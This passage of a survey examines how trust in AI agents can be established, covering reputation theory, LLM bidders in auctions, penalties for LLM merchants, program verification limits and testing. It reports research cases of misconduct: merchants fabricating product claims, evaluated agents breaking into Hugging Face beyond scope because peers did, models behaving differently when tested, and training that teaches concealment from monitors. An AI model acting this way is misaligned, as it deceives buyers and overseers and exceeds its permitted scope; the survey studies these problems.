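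A more basic problem is that the weight given to future business depends on the provider, so the designer of an open market cannot set it. In the simulation, ordinary code did the numerical calculations, and GPT-5 Nano chose a strategy using the expected revenue. Some agents had fixed types, such as fraudsters or random raters. New agents of random types joined every round, and agents that had been inactive for more than five rounds were removed. High-quality service rose from 79 to 98 per cent of interactions over 100 rounds, but this does not show that independently owned agents would adapt as the replicator equation requires. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory reduces the unpredictability of language models to a few parameters and assumes fairly constant payoffs.

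*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) has a similar limitation. The researchers ran experiments to measure the payoffs that language-model strategies earned against one another. They then used the replicator equation to predict which strategies would survive, but they chose that learning rule themselves rather than deriving it from the experiments.

### Why a false reputation wears off

The replicator equation describes agents that copy successful strategies, but a single agent may plan far ahead. Suppose buyers think a seller is either committed, and always ships good products, or strategic, and does whatever earns it the most in the long run. Some parcels get damaged on the way, so one bad delivery doesn't prove that the seller is strategic.

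Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that a strategic seller cannot keep a reputation for being committed forever. In any Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by deviating alone, the buyers' belief that the seller is committed tends to zero with probability 1. The main conditions are:

- Every result is possible whatever the seller does, so no single result reveals its choice.
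- With enough results, buyers can distinguish the seller's possible ways of behaving statistically.
- Buyers have a single best response to a committed seller, and a strategic seller facing that response would gain in the short run by cheating.
- The seller's type never changes.

The proof is by contradiction. Under Bayesian updating, the buyers' belief that the seller is committed must eventually settle. If it settled above zero, the results would no longer distinguish the two types, so the strategic seller would have to behave almost exactly like a committed one. But buyers would then be so sure of good service that they would blame a bad delivery on the post. The seller could cheat with almost no damage to its reputation, so it would cheat, and the results would again distinguish the types. If the post were perfectly reliable, one bad delivery would expose the seller at once, and the fear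 of exposure could keep it honest forever.

The theorem puts no limit on how long a reputation takes to disappear. If a committed seller satisfies 95 per cent of buyers and a strategic one cheats just enough to satisfy 94 per cent, buyers need roughly 9,000 sales on average to go from 99 per cent confidence that the strategic seller is committed to 99 per cent confidence that it isn't. A robot that starts to misbehave after a period of good conduct could do its damage long before then. A forgetting factor also removes the long record the proof relies on. If an account can be transferred, as an ERC-8004 identity can, buyers always have some reason to think it has a new owner, so reputations can last.

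### No learning rule settles every game

Agents do not always learn to play a Nash equilibrium, though designers of trust mechanisms often calculate one and assume that they will. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied uncoupled learning rules, in which each player's adjustments may depend on its own payoffs and on what everyone is doing, but not on the other players' payoffs. This restriction is natural, since a buyer seldom knows a seller's costs. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule that responds only to current behaviour converges to Nash equilibrium in every game.

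The main idea is easiest to see in a game where two players, Alice and Bob, each mix two options at equilibrium. Bob's equilibrium mix makes Alice indifferent between her options. Her own equilibrium mix depends on Bob's payoffs, which she doesn't know. A rule that stops at the equilibrium whatever Bob's payoffs are must therefore leave her mix unchanged whenever Bob plays his equilibrium mix, even if she isn't playing hers. The same applies to Bob.

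Neither player then directly corrects a disturbance in its own behaviour, so the diagonal entries of the Jacobian matrix are zero. The eigenvalues have the same sum as those entries, so they cannot all be negative, and the equilibrium fails the usual test for stability. In Lim and Masuda's cycles with a reward of 0.2, for example, investors and trustees each respond only to their own side's payoffs, and they circle the game's only equilibrium without reaching it.

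The theorem rules out a guarantee for every mechanism, but a proof is still possible for a particular one. For example, with a reward above 0.4, the same learning rule takes Lim and Masuda's population to full trust from every mixed start. Agents can also reach a weaker goal in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2000 that if each player switches more often to options it regrets not having used, the long-run frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, nobody gains by ignoring advice from a shared random signal if everyone else follows it.

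## Language-model agents inside mechanisms with proven guarantees

In a strategy-proof mechanism, each agent's best action doesn't depend on what the others do, so the designer doesn't have to predict how agents will learn to respond to one another. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models choose that action. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, from August 2026, put them in an auction whose rules were written as constraints on A2A messages.

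### Why truthful bidding is optimal

The auction sells one item to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 90 to a bidder, and the highest rival bid is 65. Any bid above 65 wins at a price of 65, so bids of 75 and 100 are as good as 90. A bid below 65 gives up a profit of 25. If the highest rival bid is 95, a bid of 100 wins the item at a price of 95, which is a loss of 5. The bidder would avoid that loss by bidding 90.

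*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) gives a general proof that compares neighbouring bids. Suppose bids are whole numbers and a tied bid loses. Raising a bid from b to b + 1 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is exactly b. The bidder then wins at price b instead of losing. If the item is worth v to it,

payoff(b + 1) − payoff(b) = v − b if the highest rival bid is b, and 0 otherwise.

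Moving a bid one step closer to v, from either side, never hurts the bidder. No bid can therefore do better than v, whatever the rivals bid.

The proof holds however the rivals bid, even if they bid at random or conspire. It shows which bid maximizes a bidder's profit, but it can't show that the bidder will find that bid.

It also doesn't protect the bidder from the seller. *Open vs. Sealed* (2026) notes that an auctioneer or an accomplice can enter a false bid to raise the price. In the first example, a false bid of 89 would raise it from 65 to 89. The A2A rules in the August study hide bids from other bidders until the auction closes, but the auctioneer sees them as they arrive, and the rules don't prevent an accomplice from bidding 89.

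### Two models in the same auction

The study ran 30 auctions with each of two models from Meta's Llama family. Each auction had three bidders.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions won by the bidder with the highest value | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Winning bids equal to the bidder's true value | 1 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Average amount by which winners underbid | 0.93 | 0 |
| Range of winning bids | 75–100 | 90 every time |

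Checking only who won would not have revealed the difference between the two models. The smaller model's errors may have been harmless. With the sample values in the study (40, 65 and 90), a bidder who bids anywhere from 75 to 100 beats a rival bid of 65 and pays the same price. The errors would matter against a rival that bid 80 or 95.

Llama 4 Scout bid its true value every time, but that value was always 90, so its perfect score shows only that it can solve one problem repeatedly. The study also gives no figures for the losing bids, although one of them sets the price.

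Other experiments confirm that bidding error depends on the model. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured the average error in second-price bids as a percentage of the average value. The error was 0.2 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 8.7 per cent for GPT-4o and 54.9 per cent for Llama 3 8B. The paper's estimate for people, based on published experiments, is 5.6 per cent.

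### Different behaviour under the same guarantee

The way an auction is presented also matters. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested four older models because these still make mistakes. The models' most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but in this auction they don't, so bidding low only risks losing the item.

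Zhu and colleagues then replaced the sealed bids with a rising price. At each price, a bidder stays or leaves, and the last bidder remaining pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out. This auction has the same allocation and payment rule, but it is also obviously strategy-proof, meaning that at every point where a bidder could depart from the best strategy, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing. If the item is worth 90 to a bidder and the price is 40, leaving gives a profit of 0, while staying until the price reaches 90 gives at least 0. The bidder can see this without considering each possible rival bid.

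All four models bid closer to the true value in the rising-price auction. Gemma 3 27B's average underbid, for example, fell from $5.30 to $0.30. Both auctions are strategy-proof, so no one could have predicted the improvement from that property alone.

Explaining in the prompt that a bid determines whether you win, not what you pay, also reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Prompts to think about the other bidders increased the average error by $0.76. Although the explanation helped, none of the 600 plans the models wrote after reading it repeated the point. A model's stated reasoning is therefore a poor guide to whether it will bid well.

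In a further test, the more capable models were already close to truthful, so this gap may be closing. But GPT-5 mini, which bid almost perfectly in Shah and colleagues' sealed auctions, produced no usable bids in the rising-price version. It stated the best strategy but never completed the step-by-step procedure.

### What runtime checking can secure

Software can at least force agents to follow the procedure. Like the contract monitor for security-testing agents, a program in the August study blocked messages that broke the rules, such as an offer made out of turn.

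The program can't check whether a bid is truthful, because the bidder's value appears only in its private instructions. A bid of 75 is a valid message whether the bidder values the item at 75 or 90. All the auctions in the study ran with checking on, including the 29 with an untruthful winner.

Its benefits were clearer in a bargaining task where two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods. Each agent preferred a different good and valued it twice as much as the other good. Giving each agent all of its preferred good yields the highest total value, 400, while an even split yields 300, or 75 per cent of the maximum.

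| | Llama 3.1 8B, unchecked | Llama 3.1 8B, checked | Llama 4 Scout, unchecked | Llama 4 Scout, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached agreement | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average share of the maximum value | 75.8% | 78.2% | 83.5% | 82.8% |
| Standard deviation | 15.2 points | 8.3 points | 6.6 points | 5.8 points |

Checking made the smaller model's results much more consistent. With 30 trials per condition, the change for Llama 4 Scout was small enough to be chance. Neither model's average changed much, and the smaller one stayed close to an even split. The program also can't detect manipulation through the wording of a valid message, a limitation noted in the study.

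### A penalty based on complaints

In a marketplace, it may be impossible to check whether a seller's claims are true. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) studied language-model merchants that write their own product listings. The merchants were told to list only true attributes, but when they were under pressure to outsell rivals, 63 to 80 per cent of the attributes they added had no support in the product's record.

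The platform in the study sees only complaints. If h is the share of buyers misled, d the chance that a misled buyer complains, and s the chance that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake, then

complaint rate = d · h + s · (1 − h) + random noise.

The merchant's reputation r, between 0 and 1, recovers gradually but falls by a penalty each round:

penalty = c · (1 + λr) · max(0, complaint rate − τ).

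Here, c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The platform does not penalise complaints up to τ, which it sets somewhat above s to protect honest sellers. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less and so complain less often, which is why the penalty rises with reputation. With their λ of about 3.6, the penalty for the same excess of complaints is about 4.6 times as large for a top-rated seller as for one with no reputation.

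### What the penalty guarantees about honesty

Yang and colleagues define a truthful mechanism as one that makes honesty the seller's best response. They don't prove that their penalty does this, and their formulas imply that it doesn't.

Take s = 0.05, d = 0.3 and a τ of 0.075, which is 50 per cent above s. If the share of buyers misled equals the share of added claims that are false, as in their worst case, a seller stays unpenalised up to a false share of

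f = (τ − s) / (d − s) = 0.025 / 0.25 = 10 per cent.

False claims increase sales in the model, so a seller that maximises sales would make about one in ten of its added claims false. The formulas limit how much a seller can gain by lying, but the limit is above zero.

Yang and colleagues say the design protects honest sellers by construction, because an honest seller's average complaint rate, s, is below τ. This holds for the average but not for every round. If 100 buyers each complain by mistake with probability 0.05, the seller gets eight or more complaints, and therefore a penalty, in about 13 per cent of rounds. In the simulated market, though, honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 96 per cent under the beta score and 91 per cent under a flat penalty that applied to every complaint.

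The limit on rational lying didn't hold for language models, which shows that an irrational seller can do more damage than the most damaging rational one. In the study's standard setting, a seller that lied as much as it could without penalty would mislead 2.3 per cent of buyers. Yang and colleagues told models about the forgiven complaints and instructed them to stay just below the limit, but the models overshot it and misled 24 to 35 per cent of buyers. The models also ruined their own reputations, which a rational seller would have avoided.

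### Whether the merchants responded to the penalty

Yang and colleagues ran 30 merchants for six rounds in each of 30 simulated markets, using two open models and two commercial ones. The penalty alone barely changed how much the merchants fabricated. They fabricated much less when the software also added a note to their prompts after their reputations fell. When the note stayed in the prompt, the share of added claims that were false fell by about 60 percentage points for the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for the commercial ones.

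Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants restrained themselves out of self-interest. They compared the note with a generic reminder of similar length, which had almost no effect. But the note tells the merchant that its last change hurt its sales and that it should reverse that change. No merchants got this note without a penalty, so the experiment can't distinguish a response to lost sales from obedience to the note.

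In a real market, the note would also have to appear in the seller's own prompt. A dishonest owner could leave it out, and judging by the tests, the penalty alone would then change little. The penalty would still reduce the liar's sales, which protects buyers to some extent.

### A claim that honest agents stay on top

Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, makes a much stronger claim about reputation. The June paper describes a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base and vote on one another's entries. Each agent has a beta score with forgetting,

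r = α / (α + β),

where α and β start at 1 and shrink by a factor of e^(−δ) per round. An accepted entry or a vote that matches the final decision adds 1 to α, and a rejected entry or a losing vote adds 1 to β. An agent's voting weight combines r with an EigenTrust score.

In words, Johnson claims only that honest agents tend to score higher than malicious ones. The accompanying formula is stronger:

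there is a time T such that, at every t > T, r(honest, t) > r(malicious, t)

for every honest agent and every malicious one. After T, the order would never change again.

The main assumption is that honest agents together have more voting weight than everyone else. The proof sketch has three steps. First, under this assumption, honest votes match the final decision more often, so honest agents' scores approach values above 0.5 and malicious agents' scores approach values below it. Second, the EigenTrust calculation converges and favours the honest majority. Third, better scores give honest agents more weight, which improves decisions and raises their scores further.

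Johnson acknowledges that this is circular, since it assumes the honest majority that the scores are supposed to maintain. Johnson argues only that an existing majority is stable, not that one will form from any starting point. Johnson also lists other exceptions, in which malicious agents with a large enough initial advantage could prevent the separation, very active ones could keep their scores up through volume, and overly fast fading could hurt honest agents.

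The first step has further gaps. A majority of the total weight doesn't guarantee a majority on each panel of reviewers. A malicious agent could also vote honestly on nine entries out of ten and lie on the one it cares about, which would keep its score well above 0.5. *MiniRep* gives an example of this in which three malicious agents with excellent records outvote seven honest ones on a simple geometry problem. Its remedy is to judge an agent's current answer as well as its record.

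The formula also treats every agent outside the honest group as malicious, including lazy reviewers that approve everything. The reported results of Johnson's simulation with moderate adversity imply that about 60 per cent of entries were accepted, so a lazy reviewer would have agreed with most decisions.

### Why forgetting rules out a permanent order

Suppose none of these problems arises. Each round, every honest agent has a good outcome with probability 0.8 and every malicious agent with probability 0.4, all independently. Johnson's formula is then true with probability 1 without forgetting, by the law of large numbers, but false with forgetting.

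With Johnson's δ of 0.01, evidence from before the last 70 rounds makes up at most e^(−0.7), or 49.7 per cent, of an agent's total. If an honest agent had only bad outcomes during those 70 rounds and a malicious agent had only good ones, the honest agent now scores below 0.5 and the malicious one above 0.5, whatever their earlier scores were.

The probability of such a run is (0.2 · 0.4)⁷⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. But every new block of 70 rounds has the same chance, independently of the others, and there are infinitely many blocks. With probability 1, the run occurs infinitely often, so there is no time T after which the order is permanent. A smaller δ requires a longer run, but the argument works for any δ above zero.

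That particular run is so unlikely that nobody would ever see it. But milder bad luck can also reverse the order, and very little is enough when an agent has little recent evidence. Suppose an honest agent has a score of 0.8 based on 10 units of evidence, and then stays away for 300 rounds. Its score doesn't change, because α and β shrink by the same factor, but only half a unit of evidence remains. One bad outcome then lowers its score to 0.4/1.5, or about 0.27.

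### A weaker claim that could be proved

A provable version would bound the probability of a wrong order at a given time. Suppose each agent has one outcome every m rounds, and an honest agent's chance of a good outcome is always at least Δ higher than a malicious agent's. If the outcomes are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives, once the starting values have faded,

Pr(a given malicious agent scores at least as high as a given honest one) ≤ exp(−2Δ² / (δm)).

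Here are the results for Δ = 0.4 and δ = 0.01, with 40 honest and 10 malicious agents, which form 400 pairs:

| Rounds between outcomes | Bound for one pair | Bound for any of the 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000000000001 | 0.000000000005 |
| 10 | 0.04 | none below 1 |

With an outcome every round, the probability that any pair is in the wrong order at any time during a million rounds is at most about 1 in 200,000, which is almost as useful as a permanent order. With an outcome every ten rounds, the bound gives no useful limit for the whole group. A closer estimate of the probability for one pair is 0.3 or 0.4 per cent, so one or two of the 400 pairs would typically be in the wrong order.

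Johnson's simulation is closer to the second row. It has 100 agents, two new entries per round and five reviewers per entry, so each agent reviews an average of one entry every ten rounds. Lowering the bound for all 400 pairs to 1 per cent would require reducing δ to about 0.003. Old evidence would then take about 230 rounds, instead of 70, to lose half its weight, and an agent that turned malicious would benefit from its good record for longer.

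The difficult part of a full proof would be establishing Δ, because whether a vote counts as good depends on the other votes and their weights. Independence is also doubtful if the honest agents share a model, since a series of entries on a subject the model handles poorly could lower all their scores together.

The simulation doesn't test either claim directly, since Johnson doesn't report how often honest agents outranked malicious ones. Its agents also follow simple programmed rules, without any language model. It does measure the share of accepted entries that were good:

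| | 40% honest agents | 25% honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Without reputation weights | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Without hiding votes during voting | 74.4% | 72.1% |

Reputation helped, especially when there were fewer honest agents, but hiding the votes helped more because agents that copy the highest-rated voter could no longer see that voter's choice. These gains don't require every honest agent to outrank every malicious one, because a vote can still reach the right result when a few reviewers' votes are weighted incorrectly.

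Johnson states that no agent ever received a sanction, but also reports that 3.3 per cent of honest and malfunctioning agents received serious sanctions in the first scenario, so one of these results needs correcting. The simulation already stores every score, so a rerun could show which is correct and also count the pairs in the wrong order in each round.

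## Whether the trusted model itself can be verified

Every guarantee so far either holds whatever the agents do or depends on an assumption about how they behave. It would be better to prove the assumption. If the purchasing assistant had a proof that the freight company's agent never overcharges, it wouldn't need a trust score, a payment cap or other buyers' ratings. The freight agent is a program, and people have proved properties of other programs.

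### Rice's theorem

A theorem published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953 limits what such proofs can achieve. If a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it and others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem applies to "never overcharges" but not to "has fewer than 100 lines", which concerns the program's text and is easy for a computer to check.

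Like the undecidability proof for the access matrix, the proof uses the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it ever stops. For any program M, one can write a freight agent that runs M in the background and overcharges, by sending a bill for a million euros, exactly when M stops. A verifier that could tell, for every freight agent, whether it ever overcharges would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such verifier can exist. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same construction for programs that might harm people.

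### No complete rulebook for safe programs

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this reasoning to an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has a finite rulebook, and a machine must be able to check the evidence for each approval in finite time.

Suppose the only rule is that a program must never perform a certain forbidden action. A verifier can confirm any violation by running the program until it happens, but no verification procedure can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. For example, a program could search the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved.

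Other rules are even harder to verify. No procedure can identify all the programs that follow the rule "eventually answer every request", and none can identify all the programs that break it. The same is true of the rule that published output must not depend on a secret.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook fails to approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. A rulebook that never approves an unsafe program cannot approve this one, so the search never succeeds and the program never performs the forbidden action. The program is about as long as the rulebook plus a fixed amount of extra code. The gatekeeper could add it to the approved list, but the longer rulebook would then fail to approve another safe program built the same way.

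A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. It can't always save time by reading the code instead, because a program could run the gatekeeper's test on itself and then do the opposite of what the test predicts. If the test finishes early enough for the program to do this within the limit, the test is wrong about that program.

Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps missed up to 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but running it for 128 steps missed none. This is weak evidence about trained agents, which are much larger and aren't random. An agent that has learned to recognise tests would behave more like the programs written to defeat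 the gatekeeper.

### Why particular systems can still be proved safe

Rice's theorem rules out a verification method that works for all programs, but some particular programs can still be proven safe. For example, an agent that answers every request with "no quote available" never overcharges, and the proof takes one line. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) stress this point in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* and suggest building AI systems from parts with proven properties, instead of trying to verify whatever training produces.

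Melo and colleagues also point out that an ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input has L bits, a program can check all 2ᴸ inputs, so the question is decidable. They acknowledge that this isn't practical. With 8 bits per character, there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible 100-character messages, a number with 241 digits.

The more practical proposal from Melo and colleagues is to check each output as it appears and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless default. Like the contract monitor for security-testing agents, this works because the guarantee covers the combined system, so the model inside can be as dishonest as before. The method needs a program that can judge whether an output is acceptable, which they assume is available.

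Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concedes that one fixed system can be verified at one moment, but objects that checking one finite system doesn't help if the system can rewrite itself. The paper shows that no algorithm can tell, for every system now certified as safe, whether it will still be safe after its next modification.

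That concession covers much of what a truster needs. A deployed model usually has fixed weights and a limit on how much it can read, and its operator can limit how many steps it takes. If the operator replaces the model, the truster can ask for a new proof and refuse to deal with the system without one, just as the gatekeeper can refuse a program it can't approve. The more serious obstacles to verifying a particular agent are the work required to check it and the difficulty of specifying what to check.

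### The cost of checking a fixed network

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a very small network with two such units sets the percentage discount on an order of x tonnes, for orders of up to 10 tonnes:

discount = ReLU(x − 3) − 2 · ReLU(x − 5)

Each unit is either on or off, and the formula is a straight line in each case:

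| First unit | Second unit | Order size | Discount | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 to 3 tonnes | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 3 to 5 tonnes | x − 3 | 0 to 2 |
| On | On | 5 to 10 tonnes | 7 − x | 2 to −3 |

The fourth combination can't occur. The table proves that the discount never exceeds 2 per cent. It also shows that orders above 7 tonnes get a surcharge, which the designer may not have intended.

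*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that without ReLU units, the problem would be a single case, which linear programming can solve quickly. Each ReLU unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good tools skip most of these cases, but no known method is fast for every network. The problem is NP-complete, so a program can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but finding one may take exponential time.

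*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the reachability problem is NP-complete even for networks with just one layer. An extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), reports that earlier proofs of NP-completeness contained flaws, although the result was correct.

Language models are transformers, in which each position in a text can draw on information from the others. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) and *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) study transformers that read an input and answer yes or no. The basic question is whether at least one input gets a yes. If "yes" stands for a forbidden output, such an input exists exactly when the model can produce that output.

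| Kind of transformer | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Encoder with unlimited input and precision | Undecidable |
| Encoder that reads at most n symbols | NP-complete, if difficulty is measured against n |
| Encoder with a fixed number of bits per value | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| Simplified transformer in which each position attends to only one other | EXPSPACE-complete |

NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP for problems whose counterexamples may be exponentially long. EXPSPACE problems can need exponential memory, and Bergsträßer and colleagues expect their problem to take doubly exponential time in the worst case. It is this hard because a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with N can enforce a count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, which is about 10³⁰⁸ for N = 10. The shortest input that triggers a forbidden output may therefore be too long for any computer to store.

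A deployed model could never read such an input either, so the second row of the table is closest to practice. Only the result for ordinary networks is milder, although known methods for NP-complete problems can still take exponential time. These are all worst cases, and a particular model may be easier to check.

In practice, verification has mostly dealt with narrow properties. A common one is robustness, for example that small changes to an input never change the answer. Sälzer and colleagues give the example of a transformer that should accept a message only if every key is followed by a permitted value. The transformer verification methods they reviewed were all incomplete, so they could fail to confirm a true property. According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, tools for verifying simpler feed-forward networks have made progress, but verifying transformers is still largely out of reach.

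### Honesty has no formula

Even with unlimited computing power, verification would require a precise property to check. "The quote is never above €500" is easy to write as a formula over inputs and outputs, but "the quote is honest" is not. A rule against all excessive quotes would forbid both honest mistakes and deliberate overcharging, but it would need a definition of the right price. Checking honesty would require a way to tell from the network's weights why the agent chose the price.

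"Cooperative" has a different problem, because it depends on whom the agent cooperates with. Two freight agents that agree to keep prices high are cooperating with each other at the buyer's expense. *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes the related argument that individually well-behaved systems can still produce harmful results together.

Großmann also identifies three difficulties with using human intentions or values as the specification. People disagree about what they want, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of it, and what they want changes over time, partly because of AI systems. If the intention isn't fixed in advance, almost any bad result can later be called unintended, so nobody could test whether the system did what it was supposed to do.

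These difficulties are less serious for narrow tasks. A company can require that its agent never reveal a customer's address or spend more than a set amount. Ordinary software can often enforce such rules without anyone having to verify the model. The properties that would add most to a truster's confidence are therefore also the hardest to state.

### What 300 successful trials prove

Testing avoids part of this problem, because people can judge individual answers without a general formula. Suppose the freight agent gives 300 quotes and reviewers find nothing wrong with any of them. If it failed independently with probability 1 per cent each time, the chance of this result would be

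0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

Its failure rate is therefore below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That limit may be too high for a busy agent, since one that gives 10,000 quotes a day could give up to 100 bad ones. Lowering the limit to 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

*Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system* (D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero, 2022) builds this kind of reasoning into a logic. A process counts as trustworthy if the observed frequency of a result is close enough to its intended probability. For example, a fair coin should give between about 40 and 60 heads in 100 tosses, at the usual 95 per cent level. If it gives 30, one cannot conclude within the logic that the process is trustworthy. The logic also has rules for when trust in separate results carries over to combinations of them.

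Like the calculation for the freight agent, this logic assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 requests are slight variations on ten questions, they contain much less evidence than 300 different ones. The trials must also resemble the agent's real work, and there are several ways in which they may not:

- **Retraining.** The count has to start again when the operator changes the model, since even models from the same family can behave very differently, as the two Llama models did in the auction. Retraining in response to a failed test may also hide the problem. Großmann cites 2025 work by Baker and colleagues showing that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can encourage it to conceal misbehaviour.
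- **Memory.** A test usually starts with a clean memory, while a deployed agent may have months of stored text. The test would therefore miss an instruction that somebody plants there later, as in the attacks that Jiang and colleagues tried.
- **Other agents.** In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann quotes one of them as noting that the attack was outside the intended scope but that its peers were taking part, so it should continue. Testing that agent alone might not have revealed this behaviour.
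- **Recognising tests.** Großmann cites a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Another 2026 study, by Kale and colleagues, found that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know about it.

The models in the study by Deckenbach and colleagues may have learned in training to associate a certain style of question with refusal. The study doesn't show that they behave well during tests in order to deceive anyone. In either case, the measured refusal rate is misleading, because real requests may not have that style.

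### When tests cannot tell two agents apart

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes this concern as a theorem. An agent is "evaluation-aware" if its behaviour depends on some signal correlated with being tested, such as unusually tidy wording. Suppose one freight agent always quotes honestly, and another does so only when it detects such a signal. If every test contains the signal, both agents produce the same distribution of results, so no analysis of those results can tell them apart, however many tests are run.

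Good results do not change the truster's belief, because each one is equally likely under both hypotheses. If the truster initially gives a probability of 1 per cent to the agent being the second kind, the probability is still 1 per cent after a million good results.

The theorem requires that the second agent behave perfectly under test, but a less reliable agent can also get through. Suppose an agent overcharges on half of its real orders, and also on half of any tests it mistakes for real orders. If it makes this mistake once in a thousand tests, it passes all 300 with probability

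(1 − 0.0005)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

The truster would then conclude that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, when it is actually 50 per cent.

Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper can read the whole program and still can't always work out what it will do, whereas Santos-Grueiro's evaluator lacks information that reading the program might provide. Santos-Grueiro therefore suggests using evidence from inside the model. He also stresses that tests can still find failures and measure how well an agent behaves under the conditions tested.

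Another remedy is to remove the signal. The purchasing company could choose 300 past orders at random and compare the invoices with the agreed prices. The freight agent couldn't have known which orders the company would check, so the statistical bound would apply to all the past orders from which the sample was drawn. The check detects only failures that somebody can recognise afterwards, and the bound doesn't cover future orders, when the agent might behave differently.

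### Checking which model produced an answer

Test results are useful only if the freight company still uses the model that passed. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) proposes a way to check this. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With the same prompt, settings, software and type of hardware, it should produce the same tokens again. A checker can therefore give an identical model the prompt and the first part of an answer, let it continue, and compare the result with the original.

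In one experiment, generating a 792-token answer took 32.13 seconds, and checking its last 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds. Chong and colleagues describe the check as more than 12 times faster, but the saving comes from checking only part of the answer. The check took about 0.052 seconds per token, compared with 0.041 for generation, so checking the whole answer this way would save no time.

To catch small changes at low cost, several checkers each examine a few randomly chosen segments. If f of k segments are false, and q checkers each examine r segments, the chance that at least one of them finds a false segment is

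1 − (C(k − f, r) / C(k, r))^q,

where C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose r segments from k. With 20 segments, 2 of them false, and five checkers examining 2 each, the chance is 66 per cent. If each examines 5, it rises to 95 per cent. But the checkers then examine 25 segments between them, when a single checker could examine all 20 and be certain. Dividing the work this way makes sense mainly when nobody trusts a single checker.

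The method requires identical hardware and software, which a company is unlikely to share with a stranger's agent. The checker also needs the complete prompt, including any private instructions and stored memories the model used. If the freight company revealed its prompt, the checker would see any instruction to overcharge. But the check shows only that the declared model gave this answer to this prompt, so an answer would still pass if the model were inclined to overcharge without being told to.

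### Programs that prove things about each other

In open-source game theory, programs read each other's code before they act. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) checks part of this theory in Lean. Its main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does.

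The simplest program that can cooperate safely is CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different program, because CliqueBot would then defect. But even a harmless difference, such as an extra space, prevents cooperation.

DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") avoids this problem. It searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. If the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

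Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the permitted proof length is large enough, as Critch and colleagues showed in 2022. This is not obvious, because each copy seems to need a proof that the other has found a proof, and so on forever. The argument resembles Löb's theorem. Let C be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. From the code, one can prove that if C has a short enough proof, DupocBot will find it, and C will be true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if C is provable, then C is true" can also prove C. The version for DupocBot must also keep track of proof length.

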